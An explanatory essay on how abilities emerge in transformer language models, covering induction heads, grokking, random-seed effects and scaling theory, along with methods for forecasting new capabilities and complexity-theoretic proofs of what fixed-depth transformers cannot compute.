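Researchers have worked out the internal changes behind a few abilities, nearly all of them simple abilities in small models. They compare copies of a network saved at different points in training and look for components that change when the ability appears. To test whether a component matters, they remove it, or insert it into an earlier copy, and measure the effect on the ability.

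### Induction heads

The best-studied case is the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and passes on information from those with high weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies pairs of heads that together apply a rule: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, expect B after the next A.

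One example is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "The Dursleys" is four tokens, ending in "urs" and "leys". When the name comes up again and the text reaches "urs", the two heads supply "leys".

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head has already copied into each position some information about the token before it. The position of the earlier "leys" therefore carries a record that "urs" came before it.
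2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "urs", with these records. The record at the earlier "leys" matches, so that position gets a high weight.
3. The induction head copies "leys" from there towards the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

The rule works for any tokens, and Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random ones. It can also lead a model astray. Both earlier uses of "Mrs" in the passage come before "Dursley", so models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once they had induction heads. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the induction head uses what the previous-token head has written. (Theorists have since used chains of such look-ups, called k-hop induction, to study how many layers a transformer needs.)

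Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

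To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time, the researchers altered the attention heads so that each token could also be matched by the token before it. This lets a single layer do what normally takes two. With the change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than unaltered ones did. The researchers also removed heads from trained models and found that, in small models built only from attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

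The evidence is weaker for large models, because Olsson and colleagues had as few as 15 saved copies of some of them and did not remove heads from the full-scale models. They acknowledge that both changes might have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine the work of different layers.

Induction heads alone also can't explain why few-shot scores on the 2022 charts rose only in the larger models. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same in models of many sizes, so the presence of a basic copying mechanism was not what separated GPT-3's largest version from its smaller ones on arithmetic.

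### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks sometimes get every training example right, keep failing on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly start getting those right too. They called this grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail what happens inside the network during that delay.

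Their task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count returns to 0 at 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of them. Its accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100 per cent. On the remaining pairs, accuracy stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the training data (the 10,000th "epoch"), then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

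Without being told how to add, the network learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles, a method few people would think of. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following.

1. It converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these using the trigonometric identities that schools teach:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

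sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c from 0 to 112, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and smaller for all others.
4. It adds up these scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the highest probability to the answer with the highest total.

The method never subtracts 113, because 150 and 37 are a whole number of turns apart and therefore give the same angle. It needs several frequencies because with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1, since 8 × 14 is 112, one short of 113. If the five frequencies count equally, that answer totals only about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

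Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else improved it by 70 per cent, so the rest was only adding a little noise.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training, using two new measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation for sums it had memorised.

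For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose as the network built the method that would solve the task. The ordinary loss did not reveal this progress, because it hardly changed on either the training pairs or the new ones. The loss on new pairs dropped suddenly only later, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000.

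Nanda and colleagues attribute the timing to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights during training. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so once the network had a working rotation method, weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not grok. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and the loss on training pairs and new pairs fell together.

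The sudden drop was therefore the end of a gradual process. However, the researchers knew which five frequencies to follow only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network, and they say that their measures can't predict when a jump will come. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums. To explain why a network ends up using particular frequencies, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a "lottery ticket" mechanism, named after the idea that a random starting network contains some parts better placed to learn than others.

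Hidden progress also occurs in networks that have not memorised their training data. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks saw each training example only once, so at first they did badly on old and new examples alike. They gradually learned useful internal features with no visible benefit, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

### Same model, different random start

A chart with one trained model at each size could mislead if what a network learns depends on its random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training up to 250 copies of the same small transformer, changing only the seed.

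One task was length generalisation, meaning success on inputs longer than any in training. The transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. To make this easier, they wrote the answer backwards and had markers for matching up the digits. At many sizes, the 200 copies split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

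As the networks grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually, and so did the average score among them. A chart of scores can still jump. Suppose that failed copies score 0, successful ones score 90, and the share of successes at four sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The average score rises evenly from 18 to 36, 54 and 72. But a developer who trains one model at each size sees only scores of 0 or 90, so any improvement looks like a jump, and the size at which it occurs is partly chance.

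The one real threshold was at three layers, where the successful group abruptly appeared. Networks with one or two layers almost never succeeded. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most copies succeeded only at sizes well above that, so someone who trained a single network at each size could easily have overestimated the minimum.

The two groups might have resulted from the scoring, since one wrong digit makes a 40-digit sum count as a failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over the test. This measure changes continuously with the network's probabilities, but the copies still fell into two groups.

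They found the same pattern in larger models, which were too expensive to train from scratch many times. Instead, they took 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, gave them new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on a mixture of news and questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the right format, while the others did about as well as guessing or better. With more than 20 per cent, all 80 learned the format. All the copies of a model three times the size learned it with only 10 per cent.

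Here too, the groups remained when the researchers measured loss on the exam. In a statistical test against the best-fitting single-peaked distribution, the probability of such a split arising by chance was below one in a thousand. The distribution of loss on ordinary training text had a single smooth peak, so the split did not come from some copies being better in general.

A copy that fails a test may have learned a different rule well. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions. English speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" by moving the main verb's auxiliary, but the questions in the training data were also consistent with moving whichever auxiliary comes first. Most of the six-layer networks learned the English rule and scored 100 per cent on sentences where the two rules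 give different results. Some applied the first-auxiliary rule just as consistently and scored zero.

### Learning where to look

Baherwani and colleagues connected this randomness to a particular part of the network. They had found abrupt gains in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to repeat a sequence of numbers, but some of the smaller models never did. Those that succeeded acquired the ability at very different times.

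When the capability appeared, two attention heads also changed. They had been spreading their weights almost evenly over the text, and they became a previous-token head and a copying head, much like the pair Olsson and colleagues described. Baherwani and colleagues found similar changes on other tasks, such as completing a numbered list or a sentence about John and Mary that should end with "Mary".

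One experiment tested whether attention weights were the cause by comparing the first saved copy of a model that had the ability with the copy saved just before it. Both copies were given the same prompt, but some of the earlier copy's attention heads used the later copy's attention weights. Replacing the weights in up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier copy could evidently already do the rest of the computation once its heads attended to the right places. The test can't rule out that other changes were needed earlier in training, because the two copies were saved close together and the substituted weights were computed for that same prompt.

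These attention patterns are sparse, meaning that a head must attend to a few positions and ignore the rest. Baherwani and colleagues studied why such patterns are hard to learn by inventing tasks for which they knew the right pattern. In one task, the input was 16 random bits, and each output bit said whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. Knowing two of the three bits doesn't help, because the third can still make the sum odd or even. A head that attends to most of the right positions therefore does no better than one that attends to none. As a result, the loss fell in steps, with a drop each time the network found the right positions for another output bit. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right positions from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

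In another task, a row of cells changed according to a local rule, and the network only had to attend to neighbouring cells in the previous row. When the rows were 512 cells long, it had learned nothing after 10,000 training steps. With the nudge, it started to improve after about 100 steps, however long the rows were.

Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues hypothesize that heads search for patterns independently, so a model with more heads has more chances to find the right one. If so, this would explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier and fail less often, without requiring a fixed size at which an ability appears.

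The difficulty also comes partly from the transformer architecture. MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions using fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the odd-or-even task about ten times as fast as the transformer but did worse on the rows of cells. A transformer's failure to learn a task is therefore not evidence that neural networks in general can't learn it.

### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

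*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why models' overall loss falls smoothly if they acquire abilities in jumps. It proposes that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Some skills are useful much more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.

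Suppose that the k-th most useful skill is needed for a share p_k of all predictions, and that this share shrinks as a power of k:

p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1), where α is positive

Let the loss on a prediction be b before the model has learned the necessary skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a skill the model lacks, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^α. If α = 1, b = 1 and a = 0, for example, 61 per cent of predictions need the most useful skill, 15 per cent need the next and 7 per cent need the one after that.

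| Skills learned | Average loss | How much the latest skill reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.0579 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.1% |

When the model learns the hundredth skill, the loss on predictions that need it drops from 1 to 0, but the average loss falls by only 1 per cent, too little to stand out on a chart. After the first few skills, having ten times as many reduces the average loss to about a tenth, which is the kind of regular curve that researchers observe. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large can hold ten times as many skills, so the loss falls smoothly with model size too. Real curves are far less steep. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, so ten times the parameters reduces the loss by about 17 per cent.

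"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" showed that a network's average loss can fall smoothly even when it learns each skill abruptly. The researchers trained networks on a task made of 500 odd-or-even puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, generally the common ones first, and the average loss followed a power law. But the researchers designed the data to have this structure, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary text has it too.

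Michaud and colleagues' evidence from language models is mixed. They followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, as their theory predicts, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. The losses also didn't divide into a low group and a high one, as they would if every prediction depended on a single skill. Michaud and colleagues propose that most predictions draw on many skills at once, each helping a little. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a gradual curve for a token now fits it as well as a sudden one.

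Later work supports parts of the theory. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes results from Kangaslahti and colleagues, who measured a language model's loss separately on different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to cases where developers run short of text. Repeating the same text supplies no new rare skills, so a larger model benefits less from its extra capacity.

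Other results fit the theory less well. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The fixed order of learning can hold only on average, because Baherwani and colleagues' networks learned the parts of the odd-or-even task in a different order with each seed, and some of Zhao and colleagues' networks failed to learn a skill that identical ones learned.

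### How far this carries over to frontier models

The most complete of these explanations concerns a one-layer network that adds numbers up to 112, and it took a great deal of manual work. Nobody has a comparable explanation for an ability such as writing a working program. Even in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, two prompts for the same copying task shared only about 23 per cent of the attention heads that mattered most. That overlap was well above the 5 per cent expected by chance, but far below what we would expect if one mechanism handled every case.

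Mechanisms found in small models may also matter less in larger ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on predicting artificial sequences from context. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance when their induction heads were switched off. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but still beat chance, so it must have had another way of doing part of the task. All three are tiny compared with current commercial models. Developers also give commercial models extensive further training, much of it to improve long chains of thought, and none of the experiments described here covers that training.

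The effect of the random seed is especially hard to study in frontier models, because training one is so expensive that a developer won't repeat it a hundred times to see how the results vary. If such a model lacks an ability, we can't tell from a single training run whether the model was too small, its training data was unsuitable, or a run with a different seed would have succeeded.

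## Can a new capability be predicted before it appears?

Researchers can predict a large model's loss before they train it, and often its score on a task that smaller models sometimes get right. Prediction is hard when every existing model does no better than chance on a task. These tasks matter most for claims that a kind of model cannot do something, because critics rarely make such claims about tasks on which scores are already rising.

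OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows how far ahead a forecast of loss can reach. OpenAI wanted to predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It fitted the following curve to smaller models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training computation, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much computation is used. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and it was very accurate. But no one can tell from a loss figure whether a model can write a working program.

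### OpenAI's forecast of a coding score

OpenAI therefore also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions. A model can attempt each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. In smaller models, pass rates approximately followed

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k), where α and k are positive

Averaging the logarithms of pass rates makes progress on hard problems easier to see. Suppose a model solves one problem on 50 per cent of attempts and another on 0.5 per cent. If the second rate rises to 2 per cent, the ordinary average rises only from 25.25 to 26 per cent. The average of the logarithms, converted back to a pass rate, doubles from 5 to 10 per cent.

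OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reported that its forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

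The fit spanned a thousandfold range, but it covered only problems that every model in it had solved at least once, because OpenAI could not estimate lower pass rates. The small models could therefore already do these tasks, though rarely. OpenAI also reported a trend that would have misled a forecaster. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

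### Measuring rare successes

OpenAI did not publish its full method. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) published their own, called PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The model answers the same question repeatedly until it has succeeded r times, usually once or twice. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. A model that first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt has an estimated rate of 0.005 per cent. An ordinary test would almost certainly record zero. The researchers stopped testing a question after about 100,000 attempts.

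They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest model's results from the others, using the formula

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters. Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line, which is easy to extend. Easy questions approach 100 per cent while hard ones are still near zero, so the researchers fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the results.

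The predicted success rate on HumanEval was 5.987 per cent and the actual rate was 5.990 per cent, an error of 0.05 per cent of the true value. This was the best of four forecasts. For a second series of models, trained on a different mixture of text, the error was 2.9 per cent on HumanEval, 1.7 per cent on questions about dates and 19 per cent on naming films from emoji. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because the training text grew in proportion, used about 2.6 times as much computation.

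Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model had to pick up deliberately unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five, progress sped up relative to the formula as the models grew, so a straight line drawn through the small models' results would have underestimated the larger models. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models produced no correct answer in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the trend.

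Hu and colleagues proved that if a task consists of several necessary steps, each of which follows the formula, progress on the whole task should slow down relative to the formula, so the number of steps doesn't explain the acceleration. They suggest instead that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that the fastest-improving one eventually takes over. Early results would then come from a mechanism that later hardly matters. As evidence, they show that a curve that assumes two mechanisms fits the data better, but such a curve also has more adjustable numbers. They call their test of the idea superficial, and they fitted these tasks only after the results were known.

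PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because a model that knows nothing will pass a four-option question on a quarter of its attempts.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict with other methods too, because they depend on how the model ranks the options. In an example from the 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly if it gives the whole 0.6 to one of them. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well.

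As models grew, the right and wrong options usually gained probability together, but for the same probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. This variation doesn't average out over a large test, because a shift in probability between two wrong options changes the score only if one of them is close to beating the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting a separate trend to every option of every question, but had not shown that such trends could be extrapolated accurately.

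### Fine-tuning small models to look ahead

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the hard case, in which all the available models perform at about chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. They found that a fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, so the ability appears in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, it appears in even weaker models.

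1. Take copies of a small model from different points in its training, all of them near chance when prompted.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples, and test it.
3. Describe performance as flat until the original model's loss falls to a threshold E, and as a rising straight line after that: score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B.
4. Let the threshold depend on the number of fine-tuning examples D, through E(D) = k(log D)^α + C. Fit all the constants together, then extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

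Snell and colleagues fitted this to OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. They tried four benchmarks: the MMLU exam, school mathematics problems, common-sense questions and judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. They then withheld the later copies of the small model to find out how early a forecast could succeed. They could forecast ahead by at most 4.3 times the training computation on MMLU, 3.9 times on mathematics, 2.3 times on grammar and 1.9 times on common sense.

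Another experiment by Snell and colleagues suggests that an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to a two- or threefold difference in model size. They applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16 per cent of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest model. For this family, that meant about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, or more than four times the size of the largest model. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test the forecast on.

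The method needs training examples for the task. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when a task combines many skills, and they don't know whether it speeds up a change inside the network or only brings out an ability the network already had.

### Forecasting from other developers' models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the cost of training by using 77 public models from 21 families. They collected the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Using principal component analysis, a statistical technique for summarising many scores with a few, they found that three combined scores captured about 97 per cent of the variation between models. The first alone captured nearly 80 per cent, and within each family it rose in a straight line with the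 logarithm of training computation. They then predicted accuracy on a new task with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−(b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃ + a)))

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three combined scores.

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including Persian questions and three-digit subtraction, their forecasts had much smaller squared errors than forecasts based on training computation alone. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to fit the curve to even weaker models, because too many of the original group could already do the arithmetic. They also published their fitted curves, which remained accurate for models released later, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

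However, these forecasts used the stronger models' own scores on the standard tests. For example, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks requiring many rounds of action, but they needed its scores on simpler benchmarks to do it. A developer who hasn't yet trained a model would have to predict those scores first. Some of the weaker models were also already slightly above chance on the new tasks, which made forecasting easier than in the problem Snell and colleagues attempted.

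Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first combined score mostly reflects model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates a language model's size from its ability and allows for measurement error in the benchmarks, and reports that it predicts unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, reduce the number of questions needed for forecasting by using a method from school examinations, which estimates the difficulty of questions separately from the ability of the test-takers. According to Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026), as few as 50 well-chosen questions can give forecasts as accurate as those from conventional methods, which may use 10,000 or more. Using fewer questions doesn't solve the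 problem of tasks that no model can do. If every model fails a question, researchers can tell that it is too hard for all of them, but not by how much.

Cambridge Judge Business School describes another recent method, which uses a profile of an existing model's strengths and weaknesses to predict whether it will succeed on unfamiliar tasks.

### Reading a flat curve

Among these methods, only Snell and colleagues' has worked on tasks where the available models scored near chance, and it predicted the performance of models that used about four times as much computation. GPT-3's arithmetic scores stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of computation before they rose. Even a successful forecast of this kind might therefore be possible only shortly before scores start to rise.

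A flat curve also doesn't show how high the success rate will eventually rise. Hu and colleagues derived their formula by assuming that a powerful enough model would solve the question, so the formula isn't evidence that one will. If the correct answer instead has an irreducible loss, like the constant c in OpenAI's curve, the success rate would approach a ceiling below 100 per cent.

The table compares two invented tasks, one with no such ceiling and one with a ceiling of 1 per cent. On both, the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and the reducible part of the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

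| Size relative to the smallest model | Success rate, no ceiling | Success rate, ceiling of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 0.42% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 0.65% |

On an ordinary test of 100 questions, models of the first two sizes would most likely score zero on both tasks. Only one of the tasks would ever be solved reliably, so a sceptic who ruled out both because of these scores would be wrong about that one. Repeated sampling could reveal a difference between the tasks sooner. In 10,000 attempts, a model of the second size would succeed about 32 times on the first task and 3 times on the second.

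Fine-tuning can directly refute some claims about what models cannot do. The 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models did no better than guessing on MMLU when prompted, but fine-tuned copies did better. The flat curve for prompted models therefore did not reflect a limit of the architecture at that size. The fine-tuned copies count as new models, so their success refutes the claim that no model of that design can do better than guessing, but not the claim that the original models cannot.

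The emergence of past abilities is equally poor evidence that a particular new one will emerge. Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which larger models had already beaten chance, and Ruan and colleagues took their four tasks from examples of emergence. Neither test included a task that stayed at chance, so the results can't show how often these methods would predict an ability that never appears. Wei's list of 137 emergent abilities also leaves out the tasks that models were tested on but never learned. Even a forecast that is correct for a typical model might be wrong for a particular one, since the random seed can determine whether a network learns a task.

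A claim that performance on a task has a permanent ceiling requires support beyond flat scores, such as a proof about what the network can compute.

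## What has been proved that a transformer cannot do in a single pass?

A proof can show that a model cannot do something, which failed tests cannot show, but only for the systems and resources its assumptions describe. One of the earliest proofs about neural networks, in the 1969 book *Perceptrons* by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, covers networks with a single layer of adjustable weights.

### Exclusive-or

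Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A threshold unit multiplies the inputs x₁ and x₂ by weights w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 if the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. For the unit to compute exclusive-or, its weights and threshold would have to satisfy four inequalities.

| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
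| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no training method could find any.

A second layer solves the problem. Unit A outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and unit B outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2. A third unit outputs 1 if A − B ≥ 1. When only one input is on, A is 1 and B is 0, so the third unit outputs 1. When both are on, A and B are both 1, so it outputs 0.

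Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd. Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons in which each fixed detector takes input from part of an image and one threshold unit combines the detectors' outputs. They proved that such a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one detector takes input from the whole image.

Minsky and Papert's theorem is about networks with one layer, and they proved no such limit for deeper networks. Researchers already knew that several layers of threshold units could compute any function of 0s and 1s, but had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert's intuition was that the extension to many layers would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem.

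### What universal approximation leaves out

The universal approximation theorem seems to conflict with these limits. As Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) state it in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded range. Hornik and colleagues published a well-known version in 1989.

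The theorem doesn't specify how large the network has to be, how much data it needs or whether training would find the right weights. Size alone can make the guarantee useless. One way to compute the parity of n bits is to have a hidden unit for every string with an odd number of 1s, which takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ units. That is 128 units for 8 bits and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits. Extending the solution for exclusive-or takes only n hidden units. Unit k outputs 1 if at least k of the bits are 1, and the output unit computes

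unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 − unit 4 + …

which is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. Both networks satisfy the theorem, but only one of them is practical at 100 bits.

Yuan and colleagues emphasise instead that the theorem covers continuous functions, while the answers to symbolic tasks can change abruptly. Changing one digit in a sum, for example, can set off a chain of carries. This objection is weak for inputs of fixed length, because ten-digit numbers are separate points, and a continuous function can take any values at separate points. Their stronger objection is that addition is defined for numbers of every length, while the theorem covers only a bounded range of inputs.

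### A fixed number of steps

For inputs of unlimited length, the main constraint on a transformer is its depth. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, so a longer text adds parallel work but no consecutive steps. A model with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of computation whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time, performs an extra step for every token.

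If a task needs a number of consecutive steps that grows with the input, a transformer with fixed depth must fail at some length. But it is hard to prove that a task needs those steps. Addition doesn't need them, even though children learn to carry from right to left. In binary, a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one 1. A machine can check all these possibilities for every column at once, in a few rounds.

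Yuan and colleagues list multi-digit addition among the tasks that fixed-depth transformers cannot compute, but the depth bounds they cite don't imply this. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) places binary addition in AC0, the smaller of two classes that theorists use to describe which problems can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps.

### AC0 and TC0

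AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the number of layers is the same for every input length and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.

Parity, the question of whether a string has an odd number of 1s, is not in AC0. The two-layer case illustrates why. Suppose that each AND gate in the first layer accepts some of the odd strings, and an OR gate combines their outputs. If an AND gate ignores even one bit, flipping that bit changes the parity but not the gate's output, so the gate also accepts some even strings. Each gate must therefore check all n bits, which means it accepts only one string, and the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ AND gates to cover every odd string. In the 1980s, Ajtai and, independently, Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that polynomial-size circuits with any fixed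 number of layers cannot compute parity. Majority, the question of whether at least half the bits are 1, is also outside AC0.

TC0 also allows threshold gates, which are essentially the units that Minsky and Papert studied. A single threshold gate computes majority, and the two-layer network with n hidden units described above computes parity, so both are in TC0.

### Hahn's theorems and the TC0 bound

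Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved some of the first limits of this kind for transformers. He proved one of them for hard attention, in which each attention head puts all its weight on a single position. For any such transformer, fixing a small, well-chosen share of the bits in a long input makes the output independent of most of the others. Parity depends on every bit, so no single hard-attention transformer can compute it for every input length, even with unlimited numerical precision.

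Hahn's result is weaker for real models, which use soft attention and so spread the weight over many positions. Changing one token in an input of n tokens changes the final output by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n. In parity, changing one bit has to reverse the answer, so as the input grows, a fixed network's probabilities become barely better than a guess. It could still rank the right answer slightly ahead. According to Altabaa and colleagues, Barceló and colleagues later showed that a transformer whose heads average over the highest-scoring positions can compute parity.

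Hahn concluded that self-attention cannot, in general, emulate a stack (the last-in, first-out memory a program uses to match brackets) or an arbitrary finite-state machine. Recurrent networks can emulate any finite-state machine, so this is a limit of the transformer design rather than of neural networks in general.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any soft-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers. They assumed that the signals marking each token's position are easy to compute, and that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which means roughly 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million. Under these assumptions, a single pass through such a transformer cannot solve a problem outside TC0 for inputs of every length.

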